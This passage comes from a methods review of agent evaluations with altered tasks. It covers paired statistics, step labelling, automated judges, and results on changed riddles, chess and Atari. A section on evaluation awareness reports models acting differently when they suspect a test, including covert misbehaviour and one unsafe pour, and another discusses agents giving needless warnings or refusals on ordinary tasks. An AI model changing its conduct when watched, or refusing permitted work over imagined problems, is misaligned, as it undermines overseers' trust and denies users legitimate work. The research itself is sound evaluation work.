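| Stage | What the trajectory must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interacted | A command touches the changed component | The agent searches a log file |
| Observed | The output contains evidence of the change | All three searches return zero |
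| Recognized | The agent treats this evidence as unexpected | It remarks that the zeros are odd |
| Diagnosed | The agent identifies the change well enough to respond to it | It finds that the files are in UTF-16 |
| Revised | A new method gets past the obstacle | It decodes the files and finds the words |

The final stage, "solved", is for runs that go on to finish the task. A program detected interaction by comparing the agent's commands with a list of affected tools and files. GPT-5.5 assigned the other labels after reading the whole run, including the grader's verdict. Its instructions forbade inferring an earlier stage from that verdict, but such automated judges can be unreliable.

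On the altered versions of 140 task pairs, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in 55.3% and revised in 47.1%. Most of the difference therefore arose at the diagnosis step. An instruction to watch for anything unusual would probably help Grok-4.20 little, since it already noticed changes about as often as GPT-5.5. But Grok-4.20 passed only 71.9% of the base tasks, against 97.0% for GPT-5.5, so weaker general skill may explain part of the difference.

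The labels also include what the agent was trying to do at each step. A "retry" repeats a failed method or changes it only superficially. Grok-4.20 retried at least once in 40.7% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8%. GPT-5.4-mini retried in only 15.2% of its runs, but after one retry, its next step was another retry half the time.

When agents revised their strategy, they succeeded more often if they had first diagnosed the change. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96% of these runs with a diagnosis and 68% without one, and Grok-4.20 in 64% and 20%. The other five models showed the same pattern. Understanding the cause probably helps, although changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easier to work around.

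On some tasks, you can label steps without a judge. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and always gives the same output for the same input. They reran all 11,007 simulations that the agents had set up and looked for the correct value in everything the agents had read. They could then tell whether an agent had computed the value, whether it had seen it, and whether it had answered with it.

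They used these labels to explain why GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 58.0% when it received a table of contents for the simulator's report instead of the report itself. Its simulations produced the correct value about as often as before (62.5%, compared with 65.0%), but after seeing that value, it answered correctly only 82.4% of the time, down from 95.3%. It had often skipped the report and read a file of its own that gave more digits, then truncated the value instead of rounding it. In one case the file said 2.75065, and the agent chose 2.750 over the correct 2.751.

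The same approach partly works for altered tasks. A program can confirm that the agent received the evidence by searching the tool output for a telltale string, such as nohup's "Operation not permitted", but it can't determine whether the agent understood that evidence.

### Changing the evidence to see whether the action changes

Step labels show what information an agent had, but not whether that information influenced its action. A causal test changes the decisive evidence, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the agent acts differently. For example, if the agent deletes the database regardless of whether the address is "orders-test", "orders-live" or missing, the deletion did not depend on the address.

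*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 43 cases in which an agent has to establish certain facts and then take exactly one action. For example, an agent might have to confirm that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. In the withheld condition, one decisive record was unavailable. Twenty-two of the cases also had a contradicted condition, in which a changed field in the records meant that the action was no longer allowed. The instructions and tools stayed the same. The agents were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in the harness associated with its model family.

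Withholding the record made the agents 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points less likely to act, and contradicting it made them 54.5 to 70.0 points less likely. The evidence therefore affected their decisions, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs without the record (66 of 129 in total).

In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent called the tool that would normally have supplied the missing record. This doesn't establish that the agents noticed the gap and went ahead anyway, because the count includes any call to that tool at any point in the run. The agent may have asked about a different charge, or asked only after it had issued the refund. Even an agent that requested the right record and got nothing back may not have understood what that meant. The agents called the affected tool more often when the record was missing (for DeepSeek, 2.57 times per run instead of 1.12), which suggests that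 some of them searched again. However, that average includes runs in which the agent stopped, so it is weak evidence about the runs in which it acted.

Lin and colleagues therefore varied how the agents learned about the missing record. The table shows how many of 43 runs ended in action.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
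| Also: agent is given the relevant tool responses | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Also: requester says the record was checked and is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Also: warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

When the agents were given the tool responses directly instead of having to search for them, they acted less often, though only Qwen's decrease was clearly more than chance. But 13 to 18 runs still ended in action, so a failure to look cannot explain all the cases. The agents in those runs either missed the gap in the responses or disregarded it. To tell which, a tester would have to find the request for the exact record, check that the reply came before the action, and read what the agent wrote next.

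The requester's assurance had the largest effect, making the agents more cautious. The explicit warning had little effect. Lin and colleagues interpret the added caution as a reaction to a claim that conflicts with the records. The agents may also have learned to distrust unverified assurances, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

An action in the contradicted condition fits the definition of a default error better than one in the withheld condition, because it goes against available evidence. In the withheld condition, the action lacks support, but there may be no evidence against it. In a second harness, DeepSeek and GLM acted in about a quarter of the cases that had a contradicted version, whether the record was missing or contradicted, though these figures are rough because they come from 20 and 22 cases. Fewer actions don't necessarily mean more correct refusals,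 because runs that end in an unusable answer are also counted as having no action.

Lin and colleagues ran every condition from the start, but evaluators can also replay a recorded run from the point where the evidence changes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one search result at one step and lets the agent continue, with everything before that step identical. Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions after the first successful simulation and continued each run in two ways, with the full report and with the table of contents. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the table of contents (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Because the simulation was the same in both, the loss came from how the agent received the result.

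A replay can leak the evidence it is supposed to remove. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes how an agent's recorded thoughts carry over information it saw earlier. If an agent has already written "the address is orders-live", hiding the settings file afterwards achieves little, so the replay has to start before the evidence first appears.

Agents also vary from run to run, so some actions will change even if the evidence doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. For an agent, this means running each unchanged case twice and counting how often the action differs.

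### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent attempts both versions of 100 task pairs once.

| | Passes altered task | Fails altered task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes base task | 60 | 25 |
| Fails base task | 5 | 10 |

The agent passes 85 base tasks and 65 altered ones, so the adaptation gap is 20 points. To estimate the uncertainty, we score each pair 1 if the agent passed only the base task, −1 if it passed only the altered task and 0 otherwise. The average score is (25 − 5)/100 = 0.20. The variance is (25 + 5)/100 − 0.20² = 0.26, and the standard error is √(0.26/100), or about 0.051. The 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.051, or about 10 to 30 points.

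Treating the base and altered results as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, about 8 to 32 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a task that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other, and subtracting one result from the other removes this shared difficulty.

The exact McNemar test, which *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses for paired pass-or-fail results, counts only the 30 pairs whose results differ. If the change had no effect, these pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

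This shows that the change made the tasks harder for this agent, but not that the agent made 20 or 25 default errors. The next step is to sort the 25 failures by what the agent produced.

| Result on the altered task | Runs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The output that the usual method gives there | 15 | Default error, if evidence was available |
| A different wrong output after a change of method | 6 | The agent tried to adapt and failed |
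| No usable output | 4 | Undecided without reading the trajectory |

The estimate is now 15 likely default errors in 100 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 23%. These errors make up 60% of the 25 failures, but the interval for that share is wide, about 41% to 77%, because there are so few failures. If the agent then passes 12 of these 15 tasks in the disclosed version, lack of skill is unlikely to explain its original failures on those 12.

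The 5 pairs in which the agent passed only the altered task suggest that the results are noisy. The change may have made some of those tasks easier, but the agent may also have been unlucky on the base task. If bad luck is equally likely on either version, it could also explain about 5 of the 25 failures. The 10 pairs in which the agent failed both versions may include more default errors, but lack of skill is the simpler explanation.

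### Why repeated runs are not independent

Running each version several times reduces the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues used five runs per task. With 100 pairs, this gives 500 runs of each version, but they contain less information than single runs of 500 different tasks. If an agent always misreads a certain file, it will fail the task that uses that file five times for the same reason.

Repeated runs of the same task add less information the more strongly their results are correlated. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, n total runs are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, 500 runs in groups of five are equivalent to 500/3, or about 167. Treating them as 500 independent results makes the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. This problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding by Messing that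 standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) averages the differences within each task first and then across tasks. If an agent passes a base task in five of five runs and its altered version in two of five, that pair scores 0.6. The interval comes from the 100 pair scores. Another option is to repeatedly draw whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and recalculate the gap each time, as the software library described in *evalci* (2026) does. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents' memory, likewise treats 180 paired runs as 60 independent units, because they come from 60 tasks with three runs each.

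Results on different tasks can be correlated too. AGNI may keep up to eight altered versions of one base task, and an agent that is bad at the base task may be bad at all of them. If several versions end up in the same test, the calculation should treat them as one group. But the correlation can be small. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program games, share 11 game files, and results on tasks with the same file were practically uncorrelated.

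More runs per task cannot make up for a small number of tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) runs each of its fifteen tasks five times per condition and treats its intervals as approximate descriptions of those fifteen tasks. A tester with 500 runs will usually get a narrower interval from 250 tasks with two runs each than from 100 tasks with five. Five runs per task are better for finding out whether a particular default error happens every time or only occasionally.

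## How such tests mislead, and the controls to add

More tasks and runs help measure an adaptation gap more precisely, but they don't help if the test rewards the wrong behaviour. An agent that believed everything it read would do well on altered tasks, because the surprising evidence in them is always true. In real use, the same agent would also believe an outdated note or a faulty tool.

### Agents that give up a sound assumption

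The opposite of a default error is trusting a false tool result over a sound assumption. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, testing 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. After each tool ran, they changed the part of its output that mattered. For example, a search for the German chancellor returned the name of a former one, Olaf Scholz. In 300 arithmetic problems, they multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of them.

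The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer, counting only runs in which the agent saw that content. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
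| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is better evidence of a fault, because an agent that doesn't know an answer has good reason to accept what a search returns. An override can still be reasonable if the fact may have changed since the model's training, but the override rate for searches was also above one half for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading false search results.

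The searches were a hard test because Yang, Song and colleagues fixed the false answer to each question in advance. A second search was likely to repeat it, and the model's own knowledge may have been the only evidence against it. Sheng and colleagues gave agents stale and false claims that they could always check, but the agents still followed them in 83% of runs. The test had 55 cases from 11 workflows, and each of 14 combinations of model and harness attempted every case five times. The rate ranged from 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness to 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a harness called OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the false path in all 25 runs of a workflow about whether a database migration could go ahead. In the run that Sheng and colleagues describe, it read a downloaded script before running it, saw that the script would overwrite the decision, and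 consulted the current records first.

Test results can depend heavily on how the false information reaches the agent. Across six models, Yang, Song and colleagues found that agents adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers when a code tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The agents had a tool in only one of the two conditions, so the source may not fully explain the difference. Still, a tester who pastes false tool output into the prompt could miss most of these errors.

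Agents sometimes notice the conflict and give the wrong answer anyway. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 87.9% and 96.0% of the code runs where they adopted a wrong number. But *AgentPerturb* (2026) examines 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded with the original inputs and failed with altered ones, and in 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The Qwen models may have had more to object to because a model can work out a sum for itself.

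An older study, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), shows what a one-sided test would miss. It gave six models 1,294 questions with documents that contained either the right answer or an altered one. Wu, Wu and Zou point out that a model could pass a test made up only of wrong documents by ignoring every document. Conversely, a model could do well on a test made up only of altered tasks by believing everything. When only the document was right, GPT-4o followed it 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%, so a test with only such cases would have rated them about equal. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still followed the document 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 31.3%.

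A test therefore needs both true and false surprises, and they should look alike. In the log-counting task, the true surprise is that the files are in UTF-16. To create a false one, the tester could leave the files in UTF-8 and add a note saying they are in UTF-16. An agent that checks the raw bytes will find the real encoding and pass in both cases, but an agent that always assumes UTF-8 or always trusts the note will fail in one.

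The two success rates should stay separate, because a change that improves one can lower the other. When Yang, Song and colleagues told agents to compare tool results with their own knowledge, the agents adopted false search results less often (67.6% of the time, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%.

### False alarms

An agent can also see a change where there is none. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in LongChang, a set of simulated rooms where they could push, throw and build things. Fourteen rooms each had one altered physical law, and one control room had ordinary physics. The models got no hint that any law might be different. Another language model judged their reports and rejected 13 of the 36 from the control room (36.1%).

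DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. The 36.1% includes both false alarms and reports that the judge rejected for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. No person checked the judge's verdicts.

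An agent that hardly looks for altered laws will seldom raise a false alarm, so a low number of rejected reports is not always a good sign. Five models had no rejected reports in the control room, but four of them also discovered no altered laws in the other rooms. One of these four, Gemini-3.7-Flash, stopped after an average of 10.9 of its 100 available turns. Only the fifth model, GPT-6-Astra, made discoveries in the other rooms.

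A test with no unaltered tasks favors agents that report problems whether or not they exist. Suppose agent A reports a problem in 90% of altered tasks and 60% of unaltered ones, while agent B does so in 75% and 5% (invented figures). A looks better on the altered tasks alone. Now suppose that 20 of 1,000 real tasks contain a change. A makes 18 correct reports and 588 false ones, so only 3% of its reports are correct, and people would soon stop reading them. B makes 15 correct reports and 49 false ones, so 23% of its reports are correct.

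The paired design already includes base tasks, but a grader that only checks the final result won't record false alarms. An agent can pass a base task after giving a needless warning or doing a lot of extra work to avoid a problem that doesn't exist. The tester should count these false alarms separately.

It also helps to include some ordinary tasks with a harmless oddity. In the database example, the address could be "orders-live" while the project's records show that this names a test copy. The agent should check the records and then delete the data as asked. If it still refuses after reading them, it is reacting to the name.

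### Added difficulty, floors and ceilings

The disclosed version is the main control for added difficulty. Across the 140 task pairs, Singh and colleagues found that disclosure recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. On average, over a quarter of the gap therefore remained even when the agents were told about the change.

Disclosure also saves the agent from having to find the evidence, which can be hard for reasons unrelated to habit. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares agents on the same tasks in a large simulated company that existed before the tasks and in a smaller environment built around each task. In the large company, 175 checks failed because the agent never reached the evidence, compared with 63 in the small environment. Agents that found it passed about equally often in both (84.2% and 82.7%). A small environment built for the test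 can therefore make agents look more observant than they would be at work. The base and altered versions of a test should contain the same amount of material, and the results should include the success rate among runs that reached the evidence. That rate is a rough guide, because the runs that find the evidence may be the easier ones.

Very low success rates make the adaptation gap misleading. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B passed 36.3% of base tasks and 7.1% of altered ones. After ordinary training on unaltered tasks, it passed 56.9% and 11.1%. Both pass rates rose, but the gap between them grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the training made the model less adaptable.

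Scores of zero are little help in comparing agents. Eleven of the 12 models in LongChang have a discovery rate of 0%. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes three worlds with unfamiliar physics, and none of the 15 trials in the hardest one passed. Even if those trials were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 18%. Failure rates of 100% cause the same problem. In 53 of Sheng and colleagues' 154 combinations of workflow and agent, all 25 runs followed the false claim, so those combinations can't show which agent is worse.

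A pilot can find such tasks before the main test, but it should use agents outside the comparison. If a tester keeps the tasks that the tested agent happened to pass and counts those same runs, lucky passes inflate both the base score and the gap. If hard tasks are unavoidable, the step labels from the previous section can still distinguish an agent that diagnosed the change from one that never saw it.

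### Altered tasks that leak into training data

Once a test is public, its tasks may end up in the training data of later models. Even training on similar tasks can raise scores. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B either on ordinary tasks alone or on the same number of tasks with half of them altered. Success on new altered tasks from the same source was 11.1% after training on ordinary tasks alone and 27.6% after training on the mixture, while success on base tasks was nearly the same (56.9% and 56.2%). The model had never seen the test tasks, so a leak of those tasks could well have a larger effect.

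Such training may make the model more adaptable, or it may only teach the model which changes this pipeline tends to make. On a separate, harder set of tasks, success on altered versions rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%. With scores this low, it is unclear whether the skill failed to transfer or the tasks were too hard.

Leaked base tasks distort the result in the opposite direction, by widening the gap between scores on the base and altered versions. A model that has memorized the usual solution will do better on the base version and may repeat that solution on the altered one.

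To check for a leak, the tester can keep some pairs private, create new pairs by changing unpublished base tasks after the model's training has ended, and compare the gap on published pairs with the gap on new pairs of similar difficulty. A difference between the two gaps is a sign of a leak.

### When the agent suspects a test

A strange environment may lead an agent to conclude that it is being tested and act differently than it would at work. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), a study of agents that look after a simulated crew, early runs contained several giveaways. Equipment readings were zero because the machinery had never run, timestamps counted up from the start of the simulation, crew members had placeholder names, and two readings in a row showed the same time. After the experimenters fixed these details, the agents no longer described the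 environment as a simulation in their reports, but they may still have suspected it without writing it down.

Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Where the reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect an evaluation in 19% of the episodes with a single reply and 6% of those where they acted repeatedly on feedback. Most of the episodes with suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of its episodes with suspicion and 39% of those without. This difference may have arisen because the hazard was more obvious in the episodes with suspicion. Suspicion also did not always make a model careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated evaluation, then decided that it was probably expected to pour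 the liquid, and poured it.

Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that gives better evidence of cause. When researchers removed the passages in which a model reasoned about being evaluated, its covert misbehaviour increased. When they inserted such passages into other runs, it decreased. A tester could use the same method for default errors by inserting or removing the suspicion of being tested at one point in a recorded run and seeing whether the agent still checks its assumption.

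Labelling an agent as suspicious of a test takes care, because an agent that meets an altered task should notice something odd. On the scale used in *Value Leakage* (2026), "this environment seems weird" is below the threshold for awareness of a test, while "this seems like an artificial scenario" is above it. The first remark may be the start of a correct diagnosis. Keyword searches are too crude to make this distinction. In a search of 1,680 runs reported in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), most matches for words such as "simulation" and "evaluator" were ordinary task language. Some agents learn from their instructions that they are in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The classifier in *Propensity Inference* (2026) does not count that knowledge as suspicion.

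The tester should apply the same labels to base and altered runs. If suspicion is much more common in the altered runs, the gap partly reflects how artificial the change looks. Leaving out the runs where the agent was suspicious gives a useful second estimate, but it shouldn't replace the first, because those runs may differ in other ways.

### Automated judges

Many of these controls depend on a language model as a judge to label runs, so the tester has to check the judge's labels too. In tests by Yang, Song and colleagues, the judge's labels for whether an agent had adopted a false search result matched the majority of human labels in 98.5% of 200 cases. For false claims in summaries, they matched in 94.4% of 126 cases. The second sample included only cases in which at least two human annotators agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

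Agreement between two automated judges is weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake, but disagreement is still a useful warning. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong output from an image tool overturned an agent's correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). But a model had decided which outputs were wrong, and two runs of this annotation disagreed on at least one of two labels for 35% of the sampled calls. The paper therefore treats the 13.9% as a rough estimate.

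A judge that does well on one kind of altered task may do badly on another. Zhang had a Claude model and a GPT model judge every answer in three worlds: one in which force is proportional to speed, one that follows Aristotle's physics, and one in which every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. In all three, the judges disagreed on more than 25% of the answers, the threshold above which a human audit settled the disputed cases.

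| World | Disputed cases | Claude judge right | GPT judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's physics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force proportional to speed | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Steady decay | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The reversal between the first two worlds is probably too large to be chance, although the numbers are small and the criteria differed between worlds. A tester who validated the GPT judge only on Aristotle's physics would have trusted it in the next world, where the audit found it wrong in most disputed cases. The audit also covered only disputed cases, so it missed errors that both judges made.

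In the decay world, the judges had to check answers for any of more than 20 banned words, such as "friction" and "energy". The GPT judge sometimes cited a banned word that the answer didn't contain, and sometimes objected to a word that wasn't on the list. Zhang found one of these faults in 16 of the judge's 18 disputed verdicts. A program can catch both faults by searching the answer for the word the judge cited and checking that the word is on the list.

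The human sample should include every kind of change in the test, as well as cases in which the judges agreed. The people who label it should not see the judge's verdict first. Their labels also make it possible to correct the judge's count, which even a small rate of wrong flags can distort when failures are rare. Suppose the judge finds 90% of real default errors and wrongly flags 5% of other runs (invented figures). If it flags 8% of all runs, the true share r satisfies 0.9r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.08, so r is about 3.5%, and more than half of the flagged runs are false alarms. If it flags 30%, the true share is about 29%, so the correction is much smaller relative to the count.

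### Threats and controls

| Threat | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes any surprising evidence | It passes altered tasks but fails when a tool or document is wrong | Add false surprises that the agent can check, and run the same tools with correct output |
| The agent is suspicious of everything | It gives needless warnings or changes its plan on ordinary tasks | Count false alarms on base tasks and on tasks with a harmless oddity |
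| The altered task is simply harder | Failures persist in the disclosed version, or the agent never reaches the evidence | Run the disclosed version, keep the amount of material equal, and report success among runs that reached the evidence |
| Floor or ceiling effects | Success or failure rates are close to 0% or 100% | Pilot the tasks on other agents, report both success rates with the gap, and label the steps |
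| Tasks have leaked into training data | The gap differs between published and new pairs | Keep some pairs private and make new ones after training has ended |
| The agent takes the environment for a test | Its reasoning mentions an evaluation, more often in altered runs | Remove artificial cues, label suspicion in both versions, and insert or remove it in replayed runs |
| The automated judge is wrong | Its labels differ from those of people or of a second judge | Check it against human labels for each kind of change, and verify its quotations with a program |

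## Results with altered puzzles, game rules and physical laws

Researchers have altered riddles and changed the rules of arithmetic, chess, video games and physics to see whether AI systems adapt. Most systems do worse on the changed versions, and some do much worse. Many of the changes also make the task harder, so it is difficult to tell how much of the decline comes from systems acting on the usual version.

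### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Much of the later work builds on a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues, who tested four models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and at least one altered form.

Their best-known task is addition in base 9. In the earlier sum, 35 + 26, the last digits add up to eleven. In base 10, you write 1 and carry 1, which gives 61. In base 9, eleven is one nine with 2 left over, so you write 2 and carry 1, which gives 62. The procedures differ only in the number at which you carry, so a model that has learned addition as a general procedure should do about equally well in both. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It passed the comprehension check for base 9 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains little of the drop.

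GPT-4's accuracy fell on other tasks too. These figures come from prompts that asked it to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out the result of a program | List items count from one instead of zero | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
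| Placing three objects by compass direction | The directions turn by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 scored barely above that when the pieces were swapped, but it kept most of its accuracy in logic. An average over all the tasks would hide this difference.

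For most tasks, the models that did best on the usual version still did best on the altered one. Longer sums were also harder in every base. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% with two-digit numbers to 83.4% with four-digit numbers in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill and some habits tied to the usual version, and that "reasoning" and "reciting" are the ends of a scale. An ordinary benchmark score is therefore a fair guide to which model will cope better with a change, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy that model will lose.

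One exception was Google's PaLM-2, which placed objects correctly 84% of the time with normal compass directions and 91% of the time with the directions turned by 180 degrees. GPT-4 almost always failed with the turned directions. The two models may have seen different conventions in training.

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 worked examples. With 16 of them, its accuracy at adding in base 9 rose to 88.4%. But an example both teaches the method and reminds the model not to use base 10, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two GPT-4 had needed.

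### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Base-9 addition is at least as hard as ordinary addition, so added difficulty could explain a failure. A better test rules this out by making the altered version easier. Jang and colleagues did this for part of ReasoningTrap, their set of 164 altered problems. Eighty of these are well-known puzzles with a change that usually makes them trivial, like the one about the infertile rabbits. The other 84 are competition-style mathematics problems with an unusual condition added.

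Models often repeated the changed condition in their reasoning and then solved the famous version. One prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Jang and colleagues describe three ways models fail to apply a changed condition: they reinterpret it to fit the familiar problem, dismiss it as a typo or mistranslation, or pay attention to only part of the instructions.

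To see when this happens, Jang and colleagues split the reasoning into paragraphs and scored how similar in meaning each one was to the solution of the original problem and to the solution of the altered one. Accuracy hardly fell when under about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, but it fell sharply above that level. When models trained for long reasoning went wrong, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. These models apparently started on the right problem and drifted towards the familiar one, so a supervisor who read only the first few paragraphs would have missed the error.

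Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, compared models with people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One altered riddle, lightly reworded, goes like this:

*Two fathers and two sons spend a day fishing and catch only four fish. One of the fathers says that this is enough, since everyone can have one. How can that be?*

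The answer to the altered riddle is four people. In the original riddle they catch three fish, and the answer is a grandfather, his son and his grandson. That answer doesn't work for the altered riddle because it leaves one fish over.

Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
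| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 did about as well as the older GPT-4.1 on the altered riddles, and Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 7 points, so a model can be familiar with the famous riddles and still respond to the altered wording. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, which most people would turn on for a hard question, and newer versions of several have since been released. The table is therefore weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

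The comparison with people also has a weakness, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. That makes sense for measuring how well people solve riddles, but most of the people therefore had no memorized answer, whereas the models often did. Someone who knows the fishing riddle by heart might well say "grandfather, father and son" before counting the fish. The participants did adapt to the question, since they looked for a trick in 63.3% of the original riddles and only 11.6% of the altered ones. A fairer comparison would test people who have memorized the originals.

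Some of the altered riddles are also less clear-cut than the one about the fish. In one, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The trick answer to the original, that the horse is called Sunday, is still logically possible. Fascendini and colleagues accepted such answers in their main results, but the overall pattern was the same when they scored the answers strictly.

### Chess and Atari players

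Researchers can use chess and video games to test systems trained only on the usual version of a game. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million parameters, tiny by the standards of current language models, to copy the moves of the chess program Stockfish in more than 500 million positions. The network receives a description of the board and outputs a move, without calculating ahead.

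The network then played two chess variants that were absent from its training. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network played on the website Lichess against people and other programs, and in tournaments against five weakened chess engines.

| Game | Legal moves | Lichess rating | Share of players it outranked | Place in a tournament of six |
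|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 1550 | 48.5% | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 1571 | 42.9% | 5th |
| Horde | 96.0% | 1178 | 8.4% | 6th |

The network's playing strength fell far more than its ability to follow the rules. For example, it still moved bishops diagonally from squares where it had never seen a bishop start. In Chess960, its performance fell more against engines than against Lichess players. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human players also rely on memorized openings, which are useless when the starting pieces are shuffled. Engines calculate their moves, so the shuffling doesn't weaken them. If this explanation is right, the Lichess rating understates the network's decline, because its human opponents were weakened too.

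In Horde, the network's input showed that the white king was missing, but not what Black's new goal was. Its poor play as Black is therefore not a default error. Even so, it won 76 of 250 tournament games as Black and only 31 of 250 as White. Capturing pieces, a good habit in ordinary chess, also serves Black's new goal.

The results for video games are worse. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested programs that had learned old Atari games by reinforcement learning, that is, by playing many times and repeating what raises the score. Their collection of altered games, HackAtari, has more than 200 variations, most of them simplifications. In Freeway, for instance, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

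For 15 games, Delfosse and colleagues also had people practise the original for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both versions. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games, while the trained programs mostly scored lower. Even IMPALA, whose scores fell least among the programs that learn directly from the screen image, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games.

In the game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position shows the ball's height. Earlier research had found that trained programs learn to use this position to decide where to move, instead of learning the intended skill of tracking the ball. They play worse when the opponent disappears or behaves differently, even though the ball is still visible. An image showing which parts of the screen influenced one program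 highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have thought the program was relying on the ball.

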